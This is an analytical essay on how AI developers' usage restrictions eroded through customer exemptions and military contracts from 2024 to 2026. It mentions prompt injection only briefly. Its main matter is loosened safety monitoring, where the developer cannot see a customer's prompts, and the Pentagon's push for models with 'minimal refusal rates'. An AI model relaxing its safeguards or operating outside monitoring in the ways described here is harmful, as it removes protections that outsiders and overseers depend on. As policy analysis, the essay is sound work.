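Suppose the bank from the earlier example is now one of 60 customers with the exploit classifier turned off. The sales team knows who they are and what they pay. The policy team knows what each contract permits, and the safety team knows how well the classifier works for everyone else. Unless someone combines this information, nobody knows how much protection is left. A board that gets a two-page summary may be no better informed than NASA's top reviewers were. This is a guess at how a developer might be organised. A company that kept one register of all its exemptions would avoid much of the problem.

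Vaughan's account fits the exemptions that managers sign, while Snook's fits the employee who stops reading the bank's logs because she has never found anything in them. Rasmussen would expect both, since reading logs takes time and refusing customers costs money.

The analogy is weakest on evidence of harm. NASA recovered most of its boosters and could measure the damage to a thousandth of an inch. But if a bank employee passes an exploit to criminals, the developer's logs may contain only a routine request, and the victims may never find out how the attackers got it. The boosters from the fourth shuttle flight sank, so the Commission listed the condition of their O-rings as "unknown". Similarly, when a customer has opted out of monitoring, the developer cannot inspect any of that customer's uses of the model for signs of harm.

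The difference probably makes drift harder to stop, because a worried employee would have no evidence like a burned O-ring to show her managers. It also makes Vaughan's account fit less well. Her process starts with an anomaly that people analyse and accept, but a developer may have no anomaly to analyse and may relax simply because nothing seems to have gone wrong. This is closer to Rasmussen's bypassed safeguard.

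AI developers can also change their own rules fairly easily. NASA's officials needed a waiver because a requirement from 1977 still applied. If a developer loosens a requirement instead of waiving it, its staff no longer need an exception, and its list of exceptions will be shorter even though protection has fallen.

### The trouble with learning from accidents

Rasmussen observes that people almost never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by following them exactly. After an accident, investigators can therefore nearly always find someone who departed from a procedure. Vaughan found a related bias in the *Challenger* inquiry. Fifteen working engineers joined the discussion on the eve of the launch, but the Commission called only the seven who had opposed launching to testify.

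Suppose 900 of 1,000 organisations let practice drift from their written rules, and three of the 900 have a disaster. Someone who studies the three disasters will find drift every time, though the other 897 organisations that drifted had none. It would not mean much if the 100 organisations that didn't drift also had no disasters, because the same rate would produce only a third of a disaster among them on average.

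The O-ring record shows how misleading it can be to look only at failures. According to the Commission's findings, as printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986), joints of the type that failed on *Challenger* were damaged on every launch below 61°F but on only four of the 21 launches at or above that temperature. The damaged flights alone might suggest that temperature made little difference, because they included launches at both 53°F and 75°F. Accident researchers seldom have comparable records of cases without failures.

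### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's idea to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. Willison worries that nobody will take the danger seriously until an attack causes headline-grabbing economic harm. He describes conditions in which standards could slip but does not measure whether they have.

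Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) give the fullest treatment in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, which they believe is the first sustained application of Vaughan's idea to leading AI developers. They argue that these companies face pressure to release products, take reassurance from past success, suffer from structural secrecy and lack independent oversight.

Their evidence is fairly thin. They say that people who urge caution at AI companies now bear the burden of proof, as they did at NASA, and cite four works for this. Three date from 2014 to 2018, before any developer had published a safety framework. Their evidence of structural secrecy comes partly from public statements by researchers who left the companies. These researchers saw the companies from inside, but colleagues who stayed might describe them differently.

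Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". Companies that were learning could also produce both the departures and the revisions of safety frameworks. They add that AI developers know much more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. They doubt that awareness is enough, and the loss of *Columbia* gives some support to that doubt, but they concede that the point is hard to verify.

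Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test, which they leave to future researchers. If companies are learning, changes to their frameworks should follow new information about safety. If they are normalising deviance, the changes should follow competitive events, and the language should become more permissive. Researchers would have to compare the texts of the frameworks rather than rely on announcements, because companies seem to announce weakenings less often than strengthenings.

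A Future of Life Institute report found that the largest AI companies had weakened key commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Midas Project, a campaign group, says in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that commitments seem to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. That is roughly what normalisation would predict, but a group that tracks changes and violations may hear less about the times a company kept its commitments.

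Some changes would be hard to classify even with complete records. Anthropic's longer interval between evaluations looks more like the pull towards less effort in Rasmussen's model than a response to a rival's release or a discovery about the AI model's dangers. Anthropic, however, defended the change as better for the tests. A rival's release could both create commercial pressure and provide new evidence about marginal risk. Researchers would have to work out which of these the company had acted on, often with little except its own explanation to rely on.

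## Exceptions for government and military customers, 2024 to early 2026

Much of the evidence on how AI companies opened their models to governments also comes from the companies' own explanations. At the start of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had public rules that restricted military or intelligence work. By July 2025, each had dropped some of those rules or made exceptions to them, and the Pentagon had awarded contracts to three of the four. Anyone can compare the old rules with the new ones, but the contracts are unpublished.

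### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activities with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version banned users from harming themselves or others, for example by developing or using weapons, but no longer mentioned the military. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported the change two days later.

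The new wording probably allowed an army to use ChatGPT to process its purchase orders, which the old wording had probably prohibited. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI, thought the change might let OpenAI support military operations as long as the work didn't directly involve developing weapons. OpenAI's spokesperson declined to tell The Intercept whether the ban on harm covered all military use.

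OpenAI's reasons changed over the following days. In its changelog, OpenAI described the new policy as clearer and more specific to each service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*. After The Intercept's story appeared, OpenAI added that it wanted to take on some national security work. It was already building tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to secure open-source software. A spokesperson quoted by Army Technology said it had been unclear whether the old policy allowed such projects.

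The DARPA project was a good reason to change the ban, but OpenAI could have exempted defensive security work and kept the rest. Readers also could not have learned from the changelog's description that OpenAI had removed the ban. This was a silent revision, meaning a material change that the developer's own account does not identify.

It is harder to tell how much protection the change removed. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and some of the custom chatbots on its site were a sign that US military staff were already using ChatGPT for paperwork. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, was more worried about future uses, arguing that the new policy emphasised legality over safety, although much of what armies do is legal, and that inaccurate models would probably add to civilian casualties.

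### Anthropic's exception for intelligence work

Anthropic kept its general bans and made exceptions for particular customers. Its *Updating our Usage Policy* (May 2024) announced a revised policy, effective 6 June, that let law enforcement in more countries use Claude for tasks such as call-centre support and summarising documents. The announcement did not mention any wider exception for governments.

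Two archived versions of the policy have that same effective date and forbid the same uses, but only one includes the clause that lets Anthropic fit a government customer's restrictions to that customer's "public mission and legal authorities". The other makes no general exception for government customers. Anthropic therefore seems to have added the clause without changing the date at the top, so a reader who checked only the date would have missed it.

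Anthropic did announce the exceptions separately, in a June 2024 post about offering two Claude models to US intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud service. It said the exceptions would allow legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, and gave as examples combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. Few people would object to these uses, but foreign intelligence analysis is a much broader category, and an analyst who can work out where an army is about to attack can often also work out where to bomb it.

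Anthropic decides which agencies qualify. On its help page about the exceptions, Anthropic lists five considerations:

- whether its models suit the proposed use
- the agency's legal authorities
- how willing the agency is to keep talking with Anthropic
- the safeguards against misuse and mistakes
- how much independent and democratic oversight the agency and its use of AI are under

These factors are sensible, but Anthropic says it weighs them as part of balancing benefits against harms. It sets no minimum for any factor, so an agency with weak oversight could in principle still qualify if the proposed use looked valuable enough. Oversight can also weaken after Anthropic signs a contract, for instance if a legislature stops asking questions. In 2024 Anthropic promised to evaluate its partnerships regularly, but not to publish the results.

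The help page also lists bans that remain in force, covering disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. The equivalent list in the June 2024 announcement did not include domestic surveillance, but it gave only examples, so the omission does not show that Anthropic once allowed domestic surveillance.

A bigger difference between the help page and the usage policy is how far they let exceptions go. On the help page, Anthropic gives one example of a permitted exception and says all other restrictions remain. The clause in the usage policy has no such limit, so an agency's contract could comply with the policy while allowing more than the help page suggests.

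### Meta and Google

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so anyone can download and run them. Its usage policy for Llama banned military uses and espionage. In November 2024 Meta announced that it would let US defence and national security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, use the models for national security work. Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, argued that this would help the United States stay ahead of rivals such as China. The ban stayed in place for everyone else.

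Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorised but had no practical way to prevent it. The ban on military use mainly restrained organisations that worry about breaking a licence, such as US defence contractors. Exempting them probably did little to weaken protection against hostile states, but it lifted the restriction for the military most likely to comply with it.

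Google changed its rules for everyone. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, it published AI principles that included pledges not to build weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms. Google removed those pledges in February 2025. Its new principles promised appropriate human oversight and due diligence, in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, said that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security.

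Google's new commitments are harder to check than its old principles. If Google had built a weapon under the old principles, the weapon itself would have been evidence of a breach. Critics would now have to show that Google's oversight was not "appropriate", which they could hardly do without seeing how the oversight worked.

Within 13 months, four leading developers had relaxed their rules on state use. Each company's decision may have made the next seem more normal, as in Volokh's account of how practices change what people believe is acceptable. But the companies also had reasons in common, since the US government wanted to buy their models and the models were becoming more useful to armed forces. The order of events alone doesn't establish how much the companies influenced one another.

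### Claude Gov and the Pentagon contracts

In June 2025 Anthropic went beyond changing its terms and offered government customers different models. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced models for agencies that work in classified environments. These models "refuse less" when handling classified information, and Anthropic suggested using them for strategic planning, operational support, intelligence analysis and threat assessment.

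There is a good case for fewer refusals of this kind. Refusing makes some sense when a member of the public pastes in a secret document, because the user may have no right to it, but it makes the model useless to an analyst whose job is to read such documents. Restricting access to people who work in classified environments is a reasonable substitute for refusals as a protection against leaks, but it protects much less against misuse by the agency itself.

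Anthropic stated that its Claude Gov models had gone through the same rigorous safety testing as its other models, but the announcement gave no results. Because two models can behave differently on the same tests, outsiders can't tell whether Claude Gov became more willing to help only with classified documents or also with other requests.

In July 2025, the Pentagon announced that it had chosen Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to expand its use of AI, and awarded each a contract worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, for national security missions. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the Pentagon did not specify the missions, though its chief AI officer mentioned warfighting as well as intelligence and office systems.

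Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement to develop prototypes and train them further on Pentagon data. The two sides would also share performance data, and Anthropic would help the Pentagon anticipate how adversaries might use AI. Anthropic cited its "strict usage policies" as one reason Claude suited sensitive work. Claude was already available on classified networks through Palantir, a defence software company. Having another company between the developer and the agency could make it even harder for the public to find out which restrictions apply.

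### Anthropic's exception and the uses it listed in 2026

In a statement of 26 February 2026, Anthropic described a wider range of military work, listing intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses of Claude at the Pentagon and other security agencies (Anthropic, 2026). In a later statement, Anthropic wrote that it was proud of "supporting frontline warfighters" with these applications.

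The general policy has banned battlefield management since at least June 2024. The ban appears as an example of targeting or tracking people without their consent, so it may not cover every kind of military planning. Whether the listed uses fit the published rules depends on details that Anthropic has not given. Some hypothetical cases show how much can depend on them:

| Use listed by Anthropic | Work that would probably fit the published rules | Work that might need a wider exception |
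|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Assessing a foreign army's movements | Tracking people inside the United States |
| Modelling and simulation | Simulating the supply of fuel to a base | Simulating a new warhead to improve its design |
| Operational planning | Planning an evacuation | Choosing people to strike |
| Cyber operations | Defending the Pentagon's own networks | Breaking into a foreign state's networks |

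The hardest case is breaking into foreign networks. The help page keeps the ban on "malicious" cyber operations. Anthropic could argue that a lawful operation by a democratic state isn't malicious, though the network's owners would presumably disagree.

Anthropic was apparently supporting more kinds of work than the one example on its help page. This does not necessarily mean it broke its policy, because some of the work may never have needed an exception and the contracts may have permitted the rest. Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon only two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That does not show it had given up its other bans, since a company in a dispute over two terms has no particular need to list the others.

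Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that the company already supported 98 to 99% of the Pentagon's potential applications, according to PPC Land. This suggests that the contracts were fairly permissive, but a count of applications doesn't measure risk. Most of the danger could lie in the remaining 1 or 2%, or in a few of the uses that Anthropic allowed.

In the version of its help page dated 16 March 2026, Anthropic also states that the exceptions apply only to models at ASL-2. It had written the same in June 2024, before it had released any model with stronger protections. But it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, and by March 2026 its most capable models all had ASL-3 protections. Taken literally, the page would have ruled out exceptions for the models the Pentagon was most likely to want.

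Anthropic may have followed this limit by making exceptions only for its weaker models, or it may have classified Claude Gov differently. The page may also have been out of date, since the clause in the usage policy has no ASL limit. In that case, a restriction that Anthropic had presented as part of the exception's design would have lapsed without announcement. The contracts could show which explanation is right.

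A copy of the help page from June 2026 still had the March date and the same ASL-2 limit. Anthropic announced a new version of the general policy on 8 October 2026, to take effect on 12 November, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reported that the weapons section now explicitly covers guidance and control software and the arming of drones. Anthropic also bans targeting and fire-control software in the new text, and keeps the ban on battlefield management.

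The government clause has had the same wording since 2024. But it lets Anthropic relax whatever the general policy forbids, so the exception can grow when the policy becomes stricter. For example, a new ban on targeting software applies to ordinary customers immediately, but its effect on an army depends on that army's contract.

### Applying the four-question test

OpenAI weakened its original protections, at least on paper, when it removed "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses. The remaining ban on weapons covered the most dangerous part of the old rule, but nothing replaced the rest. The DARPA project showed that the old ban was too broad for defensive security work, but not that other military uses were safe. OpenAI could have restored the ban at any time, though this became more expensive once it had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Apart from allowing defensive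 work, the change therefore looks like erosion, though it may have been slight if OpenAI had never enforced the ban.

As announced, Anthropic's 2024 exception looks like an adjustment rather than an erosion of its safety commitments. It lowered protection for a few selected agencies and left the general rule unchanged. Anthropic's vetting, the remaining bans and the ASL-2 limit partly made up for the lost protection, and the limit kept the exception from applying to more dangerous models. Anthropic gave examples of benefits but no new evidence about risk. It could let a contract expire, though the agency would keep any analysis it had already produced. The exception was still an adjustment in early 2026 only if Anthropic had kept the ASL-2 limit or replaced it with something equally protective.

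### The case for supplying governments

Amodei argues that democracies need AI to defend themselves and to defeat autocratic adversaries. The argument has some force even for people who distrust armies, because many people can die when an intelligence agency misses the signs of an invasion. If a developer refused to supply its government, the government would probably use another supplier's models, which might make more mistakes or have fewer safeguards.

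But the need for these tools does not determine which exceptions to make. A model that gives early warning of an attack may save lives without being allowed to choose targets. The argument from need is also strongest for states whose courts and legislatures can restrain their armies and spies, which is presumably why Anthropic asks about democratic oversight.

A supplier that takes part can also set conditions, and there is some evidence that Anthropic did. In September 2025, Albergotti reported in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* that the company had turned down requests from contractors who worked with federal law enforcement and wanted to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic's ban on surveillance also limited what the FBI, the Secret Service and the immigration authorities could do with Claude.

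The report relies on two anonymous officials who were annoyed with Anthropic, and the company declined to comment. Still, officials would have had little reason to complain about a restriction that never hindered their work. Anthropic was working for the Pentagon at the time, so a large government contract had not made it give in on the restriction.

The officials also complained that Anthropic had not defined "domestic surveillance" and might be enforcing its rules selectively for political reasons. Supporters of the restriction have reason to take this seriously too, because a company could interpret a vague term broadly for an administration it dislikes or narrowly for one it wants to please, and outsiders would find it hard to tell. OpenAI banned "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which Albergotti took to imply that legal monitoring by the police was acceptable. That rule is more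 predictable for an agency, but it protects people only as far as the law does.

Anthropic had bargaining power partly because there were few alternatives to Claude. According to the officials, Claude was in some cases the only leading model cleared for top-secret work. The July 2025 awards gave the Pentagon three other companies to work with. A customer can more easily refuse a supplier's conditions once a rival can offer a similar model without those conditions.

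## The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

By the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon had contracts with four developers, and it stopped negotiating exceptions one at a time. It told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction from Claude and to sign a clause letting the department and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Such a clause lets the customer do anything the law allows, including things the developer's usage policy would otherwise forbid until the developer agreed to an exception.

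Much of the public evidence about the talks comes from Anthropic's lawsuit over what happened next, especially the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In the order, Judge Rita Lin used emails and sworn statements to set out a mostly undisputed chronology. She ruled largely for Anthropic, and the government contests her conclusions about its motives.

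### What Anthropic conceded and what it kept

According to the court record, by January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection, and foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's public pages had not made this clear, and its help page gave foreign intelligence analysis as the only example. The Pentagon's version of the policy had banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human making the decision, from the start.

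Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either ban. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores or the prompts. It also couldn't alter or switch off a model after delivering it. Developers commonly use monitoring to make up for relaxing a rule, but here the monitoring gave Anthropic no information to act on.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but refused to drop the two on weapons and surveillance. On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for a task in which mistakes kill people. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law wasn't written to address. Better models could remove his objection about weapons, but the one about surveillance would remain until the law changed.

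The two sides also disagreed about how an exception should work. Emil Michael, who led the talks for the Pentagon, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. Still, even if Anthropic meant the offer as a concession, a commander who needs an answer in minutes has good reason to dislike a rule that can be relaxed only by calling the company.

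On 9 January Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's contracts for AI services. Letting Anthropic keep its two bans would then have required an exception to this rule.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic's rewritten safety framework took effect. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later observed that the designation treated Claude as a danger, while using the Act treated it as essential to national security.

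Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from doing business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

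### Two laws, two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, so two courts could reach opposite results. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 9 March Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation in California and the other designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

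Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing beforehand, and misused Section 3252. Some of her evidence was the Pentagon's own conduct. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about a new contract, writing "we are very close here". The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's model for finding software vulnerabilities. It had also dropped its argument that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation, and argued instead that the company might supply a poisoned update.

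The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On his reading, training Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", which might cause a defence system to "fail to engage" when needed.

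This account is much less reassuring than Judge Lin's. She found the limits on Pentagon work were purely contractual, and that the department and its cloud providers tested each model before using it. The refusals she discussed occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial Claude. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit also relied on past refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

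The judges also disagreed about retaliation. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's views on AI policy. They may have disagreed partly because Judge Lin was also reviewing the order to every federal agency and the ban on unrelated business with military contractors.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". If she is right, the ruling makes it riskier for every supplier to impose any restriction. A developer might respond by putting fewer limits in its contracts and training its government models to refuse fewer requests, since the majority treated the link between contract limits and trained refusals as part of the danger.

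Neither court held that Anthropic had a right to the Pentagon's business. Judge Lin's injunction still blocks the wider measures, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. By early October a spokesperson had told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Michael was a little less absolute on 20 November, when he was asked on CNBC whether the Pentagon used Claude at all and replied "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

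Anthropic petitioned on 13 October for a rehearing by the same panel or the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the petition on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case.

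### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI says it also contains red lines. In the excerpts OpenAI published at the end of February, the limit on autonomous weapons applied where law, regulation or department policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI announced in early March that it had added a clause that bars intentionally using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies.

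On 8 July OpenAI published a statement of national security principles. As quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the statement said OpenAI's contracts allowed no mass domestic surveillance, no use "to direct autonomous weapons systems" and no high-stakes automated decisions. The weapons limit is simpler and stricter than the February wording. Only the full contract could show whether OpenAI had since negotiated a firmer term or the statement left out a qualification.

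On paper, then, OpenAI got limits much like the two over which Anthropic lost its contract. One explanation is that OpenAI tied its limits to existing law and policy. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael objected to terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". Amodei gave a harsher explanation in a leaked internal message, calling the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and saying the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly for not supporting Trump. He was not neutral about a rival's contract, but Judge Lin also found that the government had acted against Anthropic for its speech.

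*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports on government documents that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. One, a heavily redacted contract version labelled P00003, contains a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version with the same label.

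OpenAI says that it rejected the phrase and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Pentagon also denies agreeing to it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the phrase was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The records show fairly clearly what the Pentagon wanted, but not whether OpenAI agreed.

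An all-lawful-uses clause removes only the developer's rules, so a model trained to refuse certain requests may still refuse them even when the contract permits them. By asking for minimal refusals, the Pentagon was trying to relax the model's trained safeguards as well as the usage policy.

Less is known about the other two suppliers. In February xAI reportedly accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work. In April Google reportedly agreed to "any lawful government purpose". Its agreement reportedly said the parties did not intend its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the reported terms gave Google no power to veto lawful operations, so this wording may be more a statement of shared intent than an enforceable ban.

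The same standard could spread to civilian agencies. In March the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, circulated a draft contract clause that would let agencies use AI systems for any lawful government purpose. The draft would also bar systems from refusing work because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

| Document | Main terms | Date and status |
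|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon | Allows offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection; bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | In force in January 2026; the Pentagon later stopped using Claude |
| Hegseth's memo | Requires "any lawful use" in every AI contract | 9 January 2026; an internal order |
| OpenAI contract version P00003 | Asks for "minimal refusal rates" | Linked to a document signed on 6 February 2026; OpenAI calls this version a draft |
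| OpenAI's classified contract | All lawful purposes, with stated limits on weapons and surveillance | Announced in February 2026, surveillance clause added in March; public only in excerpts |
| xAI's classified contract | All lawful uses | Reported in February 2026 |
| Google's classified contract | Any lawful government purpose, with a statement of intended limits | Reported in April 2026 |
| Civilian procurement clause | Any lawful government purpose; limits on refusals | March 2026; a draft |
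| OpenAI's national security principles | No mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions | 8 July 2026; the company's own description of its contracts |

### How "lawful" can change after signing

A contract that permits all lawful uses can come to permit more without any change to its wording. Autonomous weapons are the clearest example. No US statute bans them in general, and the main restriction is a Pentagon directive. It requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and that senior officials review many new autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can waive that review when the military need is urgent, and it can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. If a contract limits autonomous weapons only where department policy requires human control, loosening the policy would also loosen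 the contract's limit.

OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies in force at the time of signing, so later changes won't loosen its limits. If the full text confirms this, the contract offers more protection than a clause that simply permits all lawful uses. It helps less if the rules were already inadequate when OpenAI signed.

Officials can also interpret the law in ways outsiders don't know about. For years the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. A secret court had approved the programme, but in 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised it. A supplier bound to allow "all lawful uses" in those years would have had little basis to object, even if it had learned how the agency was using its product.

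Surveillance law has gaps as well. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. Government agencies have since bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, reasoning that the ruling doesn't cover purchases. The Court's 1979 decision on dialled telephone numbers left a similar gap for other information people share with companies.

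Until recently, staff shortages prevented some surveillance that the law allowed. If an analyst needs four hours to assemble one person's purchases, movements and contacts into a profile, profiling a million people would take four million hours, or about 2,000 analysts working for a year. If a model could produce each profile for ten cents, profiling them all would cost $100,000. These figures are invented, but they illustrate Amodei's argument that AI can greatly change what a surveillance power allows while the law stays the same.

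OpenAI's March clause addresses part of this problem by mentioning purchased data, but it covers only intentional surveillance of Americans. An agency that collected Americans' information while pursuing a foreign target could argue that the clause didn't apply, and resolving the dispute would probably depend on records that the public can't see.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon replies that a software company should not decide any of this. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president, Congress can refuse to fund a programme and courts can stop one, but the public has no comparable control over Anthropic's board.

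One can accept this argument without trusting the current administration. If Anthropic can refuse surveillance on principle, another supplier can refuse to support a war that Congress has approved. Officials' 2025 complaint about selective enforcement also applies. A military system built on several companies' models could be subject to several sets of company rules, any of which might change while soldiers depended on the system.

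Anthropic's defenders can answer that declining to sell something is different from deciding how the state behaves. The Pentagon could still have carried out any lawful operation with another company's model, and Hegseth said he had many suppliers. This argument weakens as the number of capable suppliers falls. If all the leading developers refused the same use, they would in effect be making a national policy that nobody had voted for.

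A supplier may also know things about its product that the buyer doesn't. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowledge of Claude's failures, and that he wasn't second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. This is a strong argument for limits on autonomous weapons, though the Pentagon could reasonably ask to see the tests and to decide for itself once a model passed them. The argument mostly fails for surveillance, because Anthropic's main objection was to what a reliable system could do under weak laws. The company has no special authority to make that political judgment for the country.

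But under an all-lawful-uses clause, unelected Pentagon officials and their lawyers decide whether a new use is lawful, often in secret and sometimes under statutes that Congress passed before the technology existed. Legislation would give elected representatives a more direct say, and OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. Until Congress acts, though, the Pentagon can argue that its officials at least answer to an elected president.

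The democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy elsewhere. Judge Lin accepted that it could, and Amodei had offered to make the switch easier. But the argument doesn't by itself justify punishing a company for the terms it asked for. The D.C. Circuit's majority would reply that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic to protect military systems, not to punish it, so the remaining disagreement is partly about why the Pentagon acted.

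### What the case shows about slopes

Anthropic's path up to February 2026 looks much like a slippery slope. Its exception for intelligence analysis grew to include offensive cyber operations, and it eventually offered to drop all its restrictions except two bans. It then refused to go further and lost its Pentagon contract, so the first exception did not lead to the removal of all limits. Volokh's conditions for stopping a slippery slope include settled views, which Anthropic seems to have had on the two banned uses.

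The two remaining limits were narrow, however. In a June 2026 Bloomberg interview about Claude's reported role in military targeting, Amodei discussed a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International called it an unlawful US attack that killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Amodei said Anthropic didn't know whether Claude had been used in connection with the strike, but that if it had, the use would not have violated the company's red lines. A ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't cover a model that helps people choose targets, even if the resulting strike is a deadly mistake.

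Protection probably fell further across the Pentagon's suppliers. In July 2025 four companies held prototype contracts, and one of them, Anthropic, had a usage policy with two firm bans. By October 2026 Anthropic was no longer a supplier, and the other three were reportedly working under some version of the all-lawful-uses standard. The loss of protection against surveillance and autonomous weapons may be small if OpenAI's limits are as firm as it claims. But if those limits only repeat what the law already requires, Anthropic's refusal did more to protect its own conscience and reputation than to protect the public.

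This second decline came mostly from a direct demand rather than a gradual widening of exceptions. Hegseth demanded the whole change at once, with a deadline and a threat, and rivals were available to supply what Anthropic wouldn't. Anthropic would have faced the same ultimatum however carefully it had approved earlier exceptions. Those exceptions may still have mattered, since they put Claude on classified networks and gave the Pentagon a reason to want more of it.

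Just Security had warned that customers would learn from the dispute that pressure works. The outcome partly supports this, because the Pentagon got its preferred terms from other companies and an appeals court upheld its exclusion of Anthropic, which had refused them. But OpenAI added its surveillance clause within days of Anthropic's public refusal, when critics were comparing the two companies' contracts. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have improved OpenAI's contract, though OpenAI might have added the clause anyway.

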